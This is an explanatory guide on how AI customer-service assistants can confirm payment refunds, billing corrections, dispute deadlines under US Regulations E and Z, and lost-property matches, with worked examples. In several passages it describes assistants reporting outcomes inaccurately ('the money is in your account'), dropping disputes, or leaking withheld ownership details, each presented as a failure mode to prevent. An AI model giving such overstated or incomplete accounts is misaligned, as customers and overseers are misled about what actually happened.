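| Payment cancelled before capture | A cancelled payment and no refund | A pending charge, then nothing | "We've cancelled the payment, so the pending charge should disappear" | "Look for a credit" | Whether the charge has gone |
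| Pending, in progress | Pending, because it is processing or the payment hasn't settled | The purchase | "Your refund is in progress" | "You've got your money back" | The next business day |
| Pending, shop short of money | Pending, with insufficient funds | The purchase | "There's a delay on our side" | "Your bank is processing it" | The same day, after adding funds |
| Bank details needed | Requires action | The purchase | "Please send your bank details so that we can pay you" | "You don't need to do anything" | Before the request for details expires |
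| Sent | Stripe's "succeeded" or Adyen's "success: true" | The purchase, perhaps with a pending credit | "We've sent $120 to your card issuer" | "The money is in your account" | The tenth business day |
| Charge reversed | Succeeded, with the type "reversal" | The charge disappears | "The original charge should drop off your statement" | "Look for a credit" | The tenth business day |
| Posted | Usually no change from "sent" | A completed $120 credit | "You've confirmed that the credit is on your statement" | "Our records show that it arrived" | Any later failure notice |
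| Failed | Failed, REFUND_FAILED or REFUNDED_REVERSED | Usually no credit | "The refund hasn't gone through, and we're working on it" | "We've refunded you" | Whether the processor will repair it |
| Refund cancelled | Canceled | The purchase | "We've stopped this refund", with the reason | "It's on its way" | Whether the shop still owes the money |

For a Stripe card refund, the "sent" statement can include an estimate of 5–10 business days. That estimate doesn't apply to every processor or payment method. Adyen warns that some refunds can take up to 40 business days, or about eight weeks.

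### A $120 refund that arrives

The customer sends the coat back, and the shop accepts the return on Monday, September 14, 2026. It uses Stripe, and nothing goes wrong:

| Date | Stripe's record | Customer's bank | What the shop can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, September 14 | Pending, processing | The $120 purchase | "Your $120 refund is in progress" |
| Tuesday, September 15 | Succeeded | The $120 purchase | "We've sent $120 to your card issuer. It usually appears by September 28" |
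| Tuesday, September 22 | Succeeded, now with a tracing number | The $120 purchase | The same, with the number if she asks |
| Thursday, September 24 | Succeeded | A pending credit of $120 | The same |
| Friday, September 25 | Succeeded | A posted credit of $120 | The same, until she confirms that it arrived |

Stripe's record shows the same status on September 15 and September 25, although the customer gets her money only on September 25. The shop couldn't find out when the credit posted by rereading the record every hour.

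### The same refund, returned by the bank

Suppose the customer had closed the card account in August. Stripe's record still changes to succeeded on September 15, and the assistant correctly tells her that the shop has sent the money to her card issuer. If it had told her that the money was in her account, that would have been false.

| Date | Stripe's record | Customer's bank | What the shop does |
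|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, September 14 | Pending, processing | No open card account | Says that the refund is in progress |
| Tuesday, September 15 | Succeeded | No credit | Says that it has sent $120 to the issuer |
| Tuesday, September 29 | Succeeded | No credit | Gives her the tracing number when she complains |
| Tuesday, October 6 | Failed, expired or canceled card | No credit | Corrects its message and asks how to pay her |
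| Thursday, October 8 | Failed | A $120 bank transfer on its way | Tells her that it has sent the transfer |

The shop shouldn't send a second payment on September 29, because the first might still reach a replacement card and leave the customer with $240. By October 6, Stripe has returned the $120 to the shop's balance and recorded an entry for it, which the shop can check before paying again.

The bank transfer is a new transaction, so it needs its own approval, postcondition and read-back. Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method, so the shop has to make the transfer some other way. The shop should keep the transfer linked to the failed refund in its records. Otherwise, a colleague who later finds the failure may pay her again.

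### Watching after the message

If nobody had noticed the failure on October 6, the shop would have kept $120 it owed, and the customer would have had a message saying the shop had sent the money. A refund case should therefore stay open after the message goes out, even if the chat has closed.

Stripe recommends that developers subscribe at least to the notice it sends when somebody creates a refund. It sends a separate notice if the refund later fails, so a shop that subscribes only to the first won't hear about the failure. Notices can also arrive late. Cash App's *Event* says delivery retries may continue for 72 hours. A shop should subscribe to failure notices and also query each open refund once a day.

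Stripe says in one place that a failure can take up to 30 days from the "post date", and in another that it can take up to 30 days from the refund request. For the refund requested on September 14 and posted on September 25, that means October 25 or October 14. Watching until the later date takes a few extra queries. A refund that is pending because of a low balance needs a separate alarm, since it can stay pending for 45 days before failing.

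A failure notice must also reach somebody. Spektrix emails these notices only to the recipients its client has entered, so one could easily go to someone who has changed jobs. A shared queue with a named owner for each case would be safer than a personal inbox.

### Cards, transfers, credit and split payments

A refund to an expired or canceled card can still succeed. According to Stripe, issuers usually put the money on the replacement card, or send a check or make a bank deposit if there is no replacement. "It will go to the card ending 4417" may therefore be wrong even when the refund succeeds. The assistant can say that the shop has sent the money to the card's issuer and that it may appear on a replacement card.

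Some payment methods can't send money back, so Stripe emails the customer to ask for her bank details. The refund stays at "requires action" until she replies. It can also return to this status after "succeeded", for example if the bank rejects the transfer because the name doesn't match the account. According to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, a customer who paid by bank transfer has 45 days to reply. If she doesn't, Stripe cancels the refund and puts the money into a cash balance that it keeps for her with the shop. The shop still has to arrange another way to pay her.

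The accounting software company Synder describes a "payment failure refund", an entry that appears when a customer's bank debit fails days after the shop has recorded the payment. The entry only cancels the record of a payment that the shop never received. A read-back that searches for any refund of $120 could return this entry, which could then be mistaken for a payment to the customer.

The system of record for store credit is the shop's own credit balance, because the credit never goes through the card network. The postcondition should cover the amount, the customer's account and the expiry date. "We've added $120 in store credit" is a fair message once the balance shows it, but "We've refunded $120" would make most people look at their bank statement. If the customer is entitled to money, she must also have agreed to take credit instead.

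Each part of a split payment needs its own refund, postcondition and status. If a customer paid for a coat with $80 on a card and $40 from a gift card, a request to refund $120 to the card will fail because it exceeds the $80 charge. The shop might return the $40 to the gift card immediately but wait a week for the card refund to post. An accurate message would be "We've put $40 back on your gift card and sent $80 to your card issuer."

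If a customer pays for an order partly by card and returns only a $30 scarf, someone has to decide in advance which payment method gets the refund. The assistant shouldn't choose during the chat, because a customer who wants cash will ask for it to go on the card.

### When the customer also disputes the charge

A customer tired of waiting may ask her bank to reverse the charge while the refund is still in progress. If both succeed, she gets back $240 for a $120 coat. When a customer disputes a charge that has a pending card refund, Stripe makes the refund fail and advises the shop to accept or challenge the dispute. Adyen blocks refunds while a dispute is active (*Why can’t I make a refund?*).

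These safeguards don't cover everything. Stripe warns that a customer can get the money back twice for a direct debit from a bank account, once through a refund and once through a dispute. It may also be too late to stop a card refund that has already gone to the issuer. The shop should check for disputes before it issues a refund, before it replaces a failed one and whenever a customer complains that a refund is late.

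A dispute can also leave the shop's records incomplete. If the customer wins, the bank takes the money from the shop's Adyen account, but Adyen doesn't report this to Spektrix, so staff have to enter the refund by hand. Until they do, an assistant reading only Spektrix might conclude that the shop still owes the customer the money and propose another refund.

### What the customer's assistant can confirm

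A customer's own assistant should search her statement for a completed credit from the shop, for the right amount, on the original card or its replacement. If it finds one, she has her money, though the credit could still be corrected later.

If the assistant finds no credit, it should first check whether the original charge is still there. The coat costs the customer nothing if a $120 charge and a $120 credit have both posted, or if the charge has disappeared. But a missing pending charge isn't proof that the shop cancelled it, because authorizations can also expire on their own. The assistant should ask the shop to confirm in writing that it won't collect the payment later.

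Disputing a charge can produce a credit that looks like a refund. Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants fight disputes, says in its *Chargebacks 101 Knowledge Guide* that US banks must resolve a debit card dispute within 10 business days or give the customer a provisional credit. The bank can take this credit back if it decides against the customer. If an assistant mistakes the credit for a refund and stops pursuing the merchant, the customer could end up with nothing, so the assistant should check whether the credit came from the merchant or the bank.

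A missing credit is weak evidence of a problem before the tenth business day. After that, the assistant can ask the shop for the acquirer reference number, which stays with a card refund on its way to the issuer and which the customer's bank can use to look for the money. Stripe may need seven business days to obtain the number, and reversals don't have one, so a shop that can't supply it on the second day isn't necessarily hiding anything.

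A customer who keeps waiting for a refund may also lose the chance to dispute the charge with her credit card issuer. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, the issuer's duty to handle a billing error depends on written notice within 60 days of the statement that contains it. If a shop twice tells her to wait for the next monthly statement, most of that time may be gone.

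### Which day starts the clock

The US Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) requires airlines to refund credit card purchases within seven business days and purchases made by other payment methods within 20 calendar days. The rule covers flights to, from or within the United States that the airline cancels or significantly changes.

The time limit for a refund starts when the refund becomes due. If the airline cancels a flight and offers another, the passenger becomes entitled to the refund when she rejects the alternative. The regulation's definition of a prompt refund, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, counts from "the earliest date the refund was requested" and refers to another clause for what qualifies as a request. Under the current rule, passengers don't have to explicitly request a refund the airline owes them.

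Suppose an airline cancels a flight on Friday, September 11, and the passenger rejects the replacement on Monday, September 14. The airline must issue a credit card refund by Wednesday, September 23. For a debit card, it has until October 4. The bank may post the refund after the airline issues it, so a credit card statement that doesn't show the refund on September 24 doesn't prove that the airline was late.

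The deadlines still apply in 2026. The Department of Transportation's *Final Rule on Refunds and Other Consumer Protections II* (2024) traces them to an act of Congress, so the department can't remove them by rewriting its own rule. The current rule also counts a changed flight number as a cancellation, but the department isn't enforcing the refund requirement if the airline rebooks the passenger and the renumbered flight runs without a significant change. A notice of July 7, 2026, extended this exception by a year while the department works on a new definition of cancellation, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection*.

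An airline also can't meet the deadline by giving the passenger a voucher she didn't agree to. CustomsMobile's *Providing prompt refunds* reproduces the requirement that the airline issue the refund in the original form of payment unless she accepts a cash equivalent. If the airline offers credit instead, it must tell her she can have a refund, and the credit must be valid for at least five years.

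The coat falls under a different rule, Regulation Z, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It gives a shop seven business days from accepting a return to send the credit to the credit card issuer, which then has three business days to credit the account. The shop accepted the coat on September 14, so it must send the credit by September 23. If the issuer receives the credit that day, it must credit the account by September 28. The issuer may post the credit later if it dates the credit within those three days, so a credit that the customer first sees on September 30 can correctly be dated September 28.

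## Billing corrections: the ledger, the next bill and the legal clock

Software can usually confirm a billing correction within seconds, without waiting for a bank. But an assistant can make the right entry for this month and still leave an error in next month's bill or in a payment that is about to go out.

### Forms of correction

"I've corrected your bill" could describe any of these:

| Form | What the company does | What the ledger then shows | What remains to check |
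|---|---|---|---|
| Credit note | Issues a document that lowers an existing invoice | The invoice and a linked credit note | Whether the customer gets money back or only a lower balance |
| Account credit | Adds money to the customer's balance | A credit waiting for a future bill | Whether this month's payment will still be the old amount |
| Changed invoice | Cancels the wrong invoice and issues another | A cancelled invoice and its replacement | Whether anybody is still collecting the old one |
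| Recalculated usage | Corrects a meter reading or call record and prices it again | A new charge, usually with a reversal of the old one | Whether the meter or record is still faulty |
| Refund to card | Sends money through the payment processor | A refund entry, with another at the processor | Whether the customer's bank has posted it |

A credit note can have several results. According to Stripe's *Issue credit notes*, a credit note on an unpaid invoice lowers the amount due. If the customer has already paid, the company can refund her, add the money to her balance or record a refund made outside Stripe. Stripe's *Create a credit note* defines this outside amount as one that "is or will be credited", so the record can exist before anyone has paid her. Whoever does the read-back then also has to find the outside payment.

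Stripe credit notes can't be edited once issued, but an invoice can have several, as long as they don't exceed the invoice total together. A $100 invoice could therefore have four copies of the same $25 credit, so the read-back has to add up every credit note on the invoice.

An assistant that sees a lower balance may be looking at an open dispute that the company could still reject. Oracle's *Opening and Resolving Disputes* describes a telecom billing system in which a dispute records the customer's objection to a charge, and a settlement later credits all, part or none of it. Either can change the account balance, but neither sends the customer any money.

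### Why a correct balance isn't enough

A credit can correct a customer's balance without fixing what caused the wrong charge. Suppose a customer cancels a $12 add-on, but the company bills her for it anyway. A $12 credit corrects the balance, but if the add-on is still active in the system, the charge will return next month. She has no reason to expect it because the balance she saw after the chat was right.

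Reading the ledger may only confirm that the disputed charge exists. CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) criticizes chatbots that answer a dispute by repeating the information the customer is disputing. The company has to compare the charge with its source, such as the price list or the meter reading.

### The checks in order

1. Find the disputed line on the bill and what caused it.
2. Calculate the right amount from the contract, prices and dates, without using the assistant's figure.
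3. Read the ledger to confirm that there is one correcting entry, on the right account and for the right period.
4. Compare the tax on the correction with the tax on the original charge.
5. Look up the amount and date of any automatic payment already on its way.
6. Look for late fees, interest or collection activity that the wrong charge set off.
7. Preview the next bill, and check the real one when it comes out.

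The check starts with the cause of the error because that determines the amount. If a customer complains about one month's charge but the wrong price has been in the system since June, the company owes her several corrections. The preview of the next bill comes last because it depends on everything else, including a price change that somebody may have forgotten to enter.

### A plan that costs $30 less

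A customer pays $90 a month in advance for internet service. She switches to a $60 plan starting September 11, but the company has already billed her for all of September at the old price. With 8% tax, the bill is $97.20, and the company will collect it from her bank account on Monday, September 21. On September 17, she asks the assistant why the bill hasn't changed.

September has 30 days, and the new price applies to 20 of them. The company owes her $20 ($30 × 20/30) plus $1.60 in tax, or $21.60, which reduces the bill to $75.60. Recalculating the whole bill gives the same total, since ten days at $3 and twenty at $2 make $70, and tax adds $5.60.

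The assistant posts the $21.60 credit, but the company has already sent her bank the request for $97.20. These are the two ways it could go:

| | Company replaces the payment request | Old payment goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| September bill | $97.20 | $97.20 |
| Credit | −$21.60 | −$21.60 |
| Payment on September 21 | $75.60 | $97.20 |
| Balance afterwards | $0 | $21.60 in her favor |
| October bill before any balance | $64.80 | $64.80 |
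| October payment | $64.80 | $43.20 |

She pays $140.40 over the two months either way. But if the old payment goes ahead, her bank balance is $21.60 lower until October, which could overdraw her account. The assistant should tell her that the company will still take $97.20 on September 21 and that the difference will come off her October bill. If she asks for the money back instead, the company has to cancel the credit when it refunds her, or she will receive the $21.60 twice.

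Suppose that the assistant makes one of the following errors:

| Error | September balance before payment | What goes wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits $20 and leaves out the tax | $77.20 | She pays $1.60 too much | Tax |
| Credits $21.60 but leaves the plan at $90 | $75.60 | The October bill is $97.20 instead of $64.80 | Preview of the next bill |
| Tells her that the payment will be $75.60 | $75.60 | The company takes $97.20 | Automatic payment |

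The balance is correct in two of the three cases. Even the missing tax would pass a simple comparison with the ledger if the assistant told her it had credited $20, because the ledger would show a $20 credit.

The independent calculation has to follow the same rule as the billing system. Stripe divides charges by the second, so an amount can change between a preview and the actual update unless the software sets the same time for both. In an example from Polar, another billing service, a customer who moves from a $20 plan to a $5 plan one day into a 30-day month gets a $14.50 credit. Polar warns that a change at noon produces a different amount from one at midnight. If the internet customer's change took effect at noon on September 11, a system that counts seconds would credit $19.50, or $21.06 with tax. A checker that counts whole days would report an error of 54 cents. Ignoring differences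 of up to $2 would prevent that false alarm, but the checker would then also overlook the missing $1.60 in tax.

Some systems delay the credit on purpose. Stripe's *Defer credit prorations* describes a trial feature that holds such a credit until the customer has paid the original invoice, then applies it to the next invoice. With that setting on, the customer would owe the full $97.20 in September, and an assistant would be wrong to tell her that the September bill had gone down.

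A customer who pays manually might send the $75.60 she was told to pay while the credit sits on the October bill. The ledger would then show $21.60 overdue for September, and the company might add a late fee or pass the debt to a collector. Removing the fee takes another entry, and the collector may be working from an old balance, so the company has to check that the fee is gone and that the collector's balance is correct.

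### Two US rules for disputed charges

A customer's complaint to a bank or card issuer may also start a legal process with fixed deadlines. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, part of Regulation E, sets out the process for electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, part of Regulation Z, does the same for credit cards and other revolving credit.

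| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| Form of notice | Oral or written | Written, to the address the creditor gives for disputes |
| Customer's deadline | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error | 60 days after the creditor sends the first statement showing the error |
| First deadline for the company | Decide within 10 business days | Acknowledge in writing within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute |
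| Final deadline | Usually 45 days if it gives provisional credit | Two complete billing cycles, and never more than 90 days |
| Disputed money in the meantime | Provisional credit if the bank needs more than 10 business days | The customer can withhold payment |
| Telling her the result | Within three business days of finishing the investigation | A correction notice or written explanation by the final deadline |

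Under both rules, the customer's notice must let the company identify her and her account, and must explain as far as possible what she thinks is wrong. She doesn't have to use the word "dispute". Under Regulation E, asking whether a payment has gone through doesn't start the process if she isn't claiming an error. But a bank must treat a request for documents as a claim of error unless she clearly wants copies for tax or other record-keeping. An assistant that sorts messages into "questions" and "complaints" could easily mistake such a request for a question.

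A bank can ask a customer to confirm an oral notice in writing within 10 business days, but it has to tell her this when she gives the notice and can't wait for the letter before it starts investigating. In *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, Federal Reserve examiner Sonbuchner (2025) lists other conditions that banks wrongly impose, such as requiring the customer to try the merchant first, visit a branch or file a police report. An assistant could repeat any of these if they are in its instructions.

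Regulation Z also bars a credit card issuer from taking a disputed amount through its own automatic payment plan if it receives a valid notice at least three business days before the payment date. For a payment on Monday, September 21, the notice would have to arrive by Wednesday, September 16. The rule doesn't apply to a payment that the customer has set up through another bank. While the dispute is open, the issuer also can't try to collect the disputed amount or report her as late for not paying it.

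### Provisional credit and final correction

A provisional credit gives the customer the use of the money while the bank investigates, but it doesn't mean the bank has found that it made a mistake.

Suppose a bank takes a $200 transfer from a customer's account twice, and she notifies the bank on Tuesday, September 22. The bank has until October 6 to decide whether there was an error. If it needs longer, it must credit the $200 by then, with any interest due, and tell her the amount and date within two business days of crediting it. It then has until November 6, 45 days after her notice, to finish investigating. That limit is 90 days for some transfers, including debit card purchases in shops and transfers that started abroad. In the first 30 days after the first deposit to a new account, the bank gets 20 business days before it must credit the money and 90 days to finish.

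If the bank finds the error on October 20, it has to correct it by the next business day and report the result within three business days of completing the investigation. The correction includes any fees the bank charged because of the error. Sonbuchner reports that some banks correct the transfer but forget the overdraft fee it caused, which is the same kind of omission as leaving a late fee on a phone bill.

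If the bank finds no error, it can take back the $200, but it must explain its findings in writing and tell her she can ask for the documents it relied on. It must also tell her the date and amount of the withdrawal and cover certain payments from the account for five business days without overdraft charges. She may already have spent the money, so the original message should have said the credit was temporary.

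According to Sonbuchner, once a bank tells a customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally can't take the money back, even if it later learns that the merchant has also refunded her. To avoid calling a credit final too early, software should choose "provisional" or "final" based on the status in the dispute system, and the assistant shouldn't be able to change the wording.

Under Regulation Z, if a card issuer credits $100 and the merchant later credits another $100 for the same error, the issuer can reverse its own credit once the merchant's has posted, as long as the timing doesn't cause the customer any charges. An issuer may also correct an account temporarily while it investigates, but the regulation's other duties and deadlines still apply.

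### When a chat message starts the clock

An assistant can mishandle a billing dispute without telling the customer anything untrue. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes chatbots that receive "I dispute this transaction" and reply politely, but never pass the message to the people who handle disputes. Checking the replies for false statements wouldn't catch this failure, and neither would reading back the account, because the assistant made no change to it.

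Apple's credit card is an example of how billing disputes can go uninvestigated on a large scale. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), when customers reported a problem on their phones, a chat opened with a prefilled message. The card agreement included the line "You may also contact us using Messages", so a message sent this way could count as a written notice under Regulation Z. In June 2020, Apple began sending some of these customers a link to an additional form. If they didn't complete it, Apple didn't pass their disputes to Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and neither company investigated them.

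This happened to tens of thousands of notices. Some customers waited a long time for credits, and Goldman reported some to credit agencies over amounts they were disputing. Apple paid a $25 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and the CFPB terminated the order in September 2025. The missing step here was a form, but an AI assistant could cause the same harm by asking a follow-up question and closing the case when the customer doesn't answer.

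Whether a message to an AI assistant counts as notice depends partly on the channel. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a bank can require customers to report Regulation E errors to a particular phone number or address only if it has reasonable procedures for referring people who report them another way. For credit cards, an electronic notice satisfies the written-notice requirement if the creditor has said it accepts such notices and the customer follows its instructions for sending them. A chat message may not count as formal notice under Regulation Z, according to Mondaq, but this leaves open what happens if a customer misses the deadline after the chatbot tells her it has opened a dispute.

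The safest procedure is to pass on every message that might claim an error and let the disputes team decide whether it qualifies:

- Save the customer's exact words and the time they arrived.
- Create a case in the dispute system, then read it back to confirm that it exists and has the right account, amount and date.
- Give her the case number from that system.
- If she has to write to a particular address or use a particular form, tell her that and give her the deadline.
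- Ask for missing details without making the case depend on her answer.

The case should keep the date of the customer's first message, because the legal deadline may run from that date. If the customer with the duplicate $200 transfer wrote through an accepted channel on September 22 but nobody opened the case until September 28, the bank would have to decide or give provisional credit by October 6. A system that counted from September 28 would set the deadline as October 12, or October 13 if the bank closes for the federal holiday on the 12th.

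The CFPB warned in 2023 that some chatbots recognize a dispute only when the customer uses particular words. Current language models should cope better with unusual wording, but an assistant may understand a dispute and still not open a case. A company can test for this by sending its assistant sample disputes worded in different ways and counting how many result in a case.

### Bills outside these rules

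Regulations E and Z don't cover most mistakes on utility and telecom bills. Benton explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (2025) that Regulation E places error-resolution duties on financial institutions, such as banks and companies that issue a card or code for electronic transfers and agree to provide the transfer service. An internet provider that charges $90 for a $60 plan has made a pricing error, not an error in an electronic transfer. Regulation Z's billing-error procedure concerns credit accounts, so it generally doesn't apply to the provider's own bill. The customer has to rely on her contract, state law or the provider's regulator.

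Regulation E can cover a payment even when it doesn't cover the bill. If the provider asks for $75.60 and the bank takes $97.20, the customer can report an incorrect transfer to the bank. If the provider asks for $97.20, the bank may find that it carried out the transfer correctly. An internet provider's assistant should therefore deal with the billing error itself, and shouldn't tell the customer that her bank has to give her provisional credit.

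In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, a passenger got a remedy without a statutory dispute process. According to Mondaq, the tribunal applied ordinary negligence principles, including whether he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. He had to bring a claim and prove it, whereas a US bank customer only has to give valid notice to make the bank investigate by a fixed date. The case concerned an airline fare, so it doesn't show how Canada handles errors on bank accounts or phone bills.

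## Lost property: confirming that the found item is the right one

A checker can use a billing ledger to see whether a $21.60 credit is correct, but can't tell from a custody log who owns the black backpack on a shelf. Somebody has to establish whose it is before the assistant tells a train passenger that the lost-property store has found her bag.

### How a program proposes a match

Staff photograph each found item, and an AI model identifies features such as color, shape and size from the picture. The owner describes the lost item in her own words and may add a photo. The program converts both records into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the descriptions or pictures are alike. It then ranks every found item by its distance from her report, nearest first, and drops those beyond a cut-off.

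*Item Matching using Text Description and Similarity Search* (2022) describes a similarity search over about 301,000 short product descriptions, with a distance cut-off of 0.4. Most descriptions had four to six words, so the program could rate two screwdrivers of different sizes and prices as nearly identical. A lost-property description such as "black backpack, silver zip" is just as short and fits many bags.

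A photograph of the lost item helps if the owner has one. *LostNet* (Zhou, Fung and colleagues, 2023) compared owners' earlier pictures of their belongings with pictures of found items and reached 96.8% accuracy on test images. The share of correct proposed matches may be lower in a real lost-property store, where the owner's item often isn't there.

The top result is only the closest match in the store. If nobody handed in the passenger's backpack, someone else's will rank first, and it may pass the cut-off easily if it is the same model. A stricter cut-off would remove some of these false matches, but it would also reject her own bag if she called it black and the AI called it navy.

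Even with a high score, the result is only a candidate match. In a release reposted by ALA, the aviation technology company SITA says its WorldTracer system finds "a definite match" by comparing brand, material, color and similar words. But two umbrellas from the same factory would match on all of these.

### Systems in use in Japan and London

JR East, a railway company that handles more than two million lost items a year, adopted a service called find in April 2026. JR East explained in *JR 東日本は「落とし物クラウド find」導入によるお忘れ物の「横断検索」サービスを開始します* (2025) that staff would photograph an item and AI would fill in its features, which staff had previously typed. The supplier estimates that this cuts the time to register an umbrella from about ten minutes to one, according to JStories' *Lost item return rate triples* (2026).

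News On Japan's *Lost and Found?* describes a service in which the owner enters a description such as "white towel handkerchief with a heart pattern", the AI picks out likely matches, and human operators reply to the owner. The supplier claims over five million items registered and 1.5 million returned in three years, according to *Lost-and-found cloud service find surpasses 5 million* (2026), a summary by AI News NQ Analysis.

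Transport for London (TfL) receives more than 6,000 lost items a week, according to the BBC's *The growing TfL lost property pile going unclaimed*. TfL's privacy notice for the service, *Lost property*, explains that software compares enquiries with found items and presents each result as "a potential match". In many cases, a person then decides whether the match is right. For hats, gloves, scarves and similar items with no personal data, the software may decide alone.

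None of these operators reports how often a proposed match turns out to be right. Several publish return rates, including Southeastern (2025), a British train company, and Houston's Hobby Airport, whose figures appear in Houston Airports' *Lost and Found*:

| Service | Items | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| All users of find, first three years | Over 5 million | About 30% |
| Southeastern, year to March 2025 | 19,381 | Nearly 25% |
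| TfL, phones, 2023–24 | 17,000 | About 6% |
| TfL, sets of keys, 2023–24 | Over 12,000 | Under 2% |
| Hobby Airport, fiscal year 2024 | 1,587 | Nearly 80% |

A return rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a backpack given to the wrong person also counts as returned. Return rates also depend on more than matching. Houston's staff trace owners through ticket stubs, phone numbers and Facebook. Southeastern's rate was 10.4% before it introduced automatic matching, but it also introduced tracking tags and trained staff at 23 stations under the same scheme, so matching alone may not explain any later change.

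DFW Airport (2024) in Texas claims the highest return rate, a daily average of about 90% with AI image recognition. According to CBS News, this is the percentage of found items that are returned, and travelers report more than 18,000 losses in a typical year. The airport had returned just over 40,000 items in five years, or about 8,000 a year. Even allowing for quiet years during the pandemic, someone who reports a loss there probably has a much lower than 90% chance of getting the item back.

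### What a proposed match is worth

To judge a proposal, the store needs to know how often the program proposes the right item and how often it proposes a wrong one. These figures are illustrative:

- 30% of the items that customers report are in the store.
- If the item is there, the program proposes it 80% of the time, proposes a wrong one 10% of the time and otherwise proposes nothing.
- If the item isn't there, the program still proposes something 25% of the time.

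For 1,000 reports, that gives:

| | Reports | Right item proposed | Wrong item proposed | Nothing proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item in the store | 300 | 240 | 30 | 30 |
| Item not in the store | 700 | 0 | 175 | 525 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 205 | 555 |

The program makes 445 proposals, and 240 of them (54%) are right. An assistant that told the customer "we've found your bag" after every proposal would be wrong almost half the time, even though the program finds 80% of the lost items that reached the store. Most of the wrong proposals go to people whose belongings never reached the store.

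The store can improve these odds with a withheld detail, a fact about the found item that staff have not disclosed to anyone outside. For example, if the backpack has a green library card in an inner pocket, staff can ask the passenger what the inner pockets contain. If owners answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, 216 of the 240 owners pass. If other people answer correctly 2% of the time, about 4 of the 205 other people pass. Of the roughly 220 who pass, 216 (98%) are owners.

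The result depends on the figures, and most of all on how hard the detail is to guess:

| Illustrative figures | Proposals that are right | Right after the withheld detail |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 54% | 98% |
| Only 10% of reported items are in the store | 25% | 94% |
| 60% of reported items are in the store | 75% | 99% |
| Other people give the right answer 20% of the time | 54% | 84% |

The calculation assumes that the detail adds something new. If the passenger's report mentioned a torn strap and the program used it to find the bag, asking her about the strap adds no evidence that the bag is hers. A red lining is also poor evidence if every backpack of that model has one. TSA's *How do I pick up my item from lost and found?*, from the US airport security agency, lists color among the details a claimant may have to give. Color helps to find an item, but a check on color alone would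 pass many people who don't own it.

Asking only one question also turns away 24 real owners, since people forget what they keep in their bags. The store could ask for three unrelated details and require two correct answers. If the error rates for each question stayed the same, about 233 of the 240 owners would pass, and on average fewer than one of the other 205 people would. But the store shouldn't let people keep guessing until they get two right.

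### A claimant who has seen the photograph

The 2% figure applies to honest people, whose descriptions of their own lost belongings match the stored item only by coincidence. A dishonest claimant describes the stored item instead. If the store has published a photograph of it, or the assistant has sent him one, he can copy the details from it and answer as well as the owner.

Suppose ten such people add their reports to the 1,000, each copying the description from a photograph, and the program proposes the item they want. If the question is about something visible in the photograph, nine of them pass. The number of wrong claimants who pass rises from about 4 to 13, and the share of owners among those who pass falls from 98% to 94%. The share could be much lower for an expensive laptop, because thieves choose what to claim and are more likely to choose valuable items.

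The store should therefore choose which details to withhold, and crop or cover them in any picture before anyone outside sees it. It shouldn't give them to the assistant either, because the assistant could reveal the library card to a customer who keeps asking. The assistant can collect the passenger's answer and pass it to a member of staff, who can compare it with the bag.

Staff should also ask open questions, such as "What is in the inner pockets?", because a question like "Is there a green library card in it?" gives the answer away. They should record the claimant's answer before they say anything about the contents, and they shouldn't tell him which part he got wrong. A friend or the person who stole the bag may still know what was inside, so staff need to check ownership and identity too.

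### From the shelf to the counter

The store should make these checks in order, because each one costs more time than the last or reveals more to the claimant.

1. **Read the custody log.** The latest entry must show that the store still holds this exact item, and where. It must not show a release, a transfer or a reservation for somebody else. If the item is between two depots, the result is unknown.
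2. **Inspect the object.** A member of staff takes the item off the shelf, compares its tag with the log and looks at the item itself. With Boomerang, a matching service for airports, staff go to verify each match that the software proposes, according to Travel Weekly's *Discovering tech solutions for airport lost and founds*. Looking at the stored photo again isn't enough, because the tag may be on the wrong bag.
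3. **Ask for the withheld details.** The claimant answers without seeing the item or its full description.
4. **Check ownership and identity.** A receipt, a serial number or an old photo of the owner with the bag connects a person to the item. An identity card only shows who is asking. The store needs both, and if somebody else collects the item, it also needs the owner's permission. TSA's *Lost and Found* requires that permission in writing.
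5. **Record the release.** The log entry should give the item number, the recipient, the time, the member of staff and the evidence accepted. A fresh read should then show one release, of the right item.

TfL emails a one-time password to people who book a collection appointment. The password helps to show that the person at the counter made the booking, but a dishonest claimant who books would receive one too, so it can't replace the earlier checks.

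If a courier takes the item, the store's log can show only the handover to the courier. Confirming delivery requires the courier's record, and even that doesn't prove that the right person received the item.

### From "a possible match" to "ready to collect"

The customer page for London, also called TfL's *Lost property*, separates two stages. TfL first lets customers know "if we think we have your item", and explains how to reclaim it only after confirming that it has found their property. An assistant can follow the same division with a few more steps:

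| What the store has established | May say | May not say |
|---|---|---|
| The search proposed nothing | "We haven't found a match so far" | "Nobody has handed it in" |
| The program proposed an item | "We have a possible match and need to check it" | "We've found your backpack" |
| The log shows the item, and staff have inspected it | "We're holding an item that may be yours. Please answer a few questions" | "It has a green library card in it. Is that yours?" |
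| The withheld details match | "Your answers match the item. We now need proof of ownership and identity" | "Come and get it" |
| All checks are complete and the item is at the collection point | "Your backpack is ready to collect", with the place, opening hours and last day | "We'll keep it until you come" |
| The courier has the item | "We gave your backpack to the courier on Tuesday" | "You've received your backpack" |
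| The log shows that she collected it | "You collected your backpack on Tuesday" | "The case is still open" |

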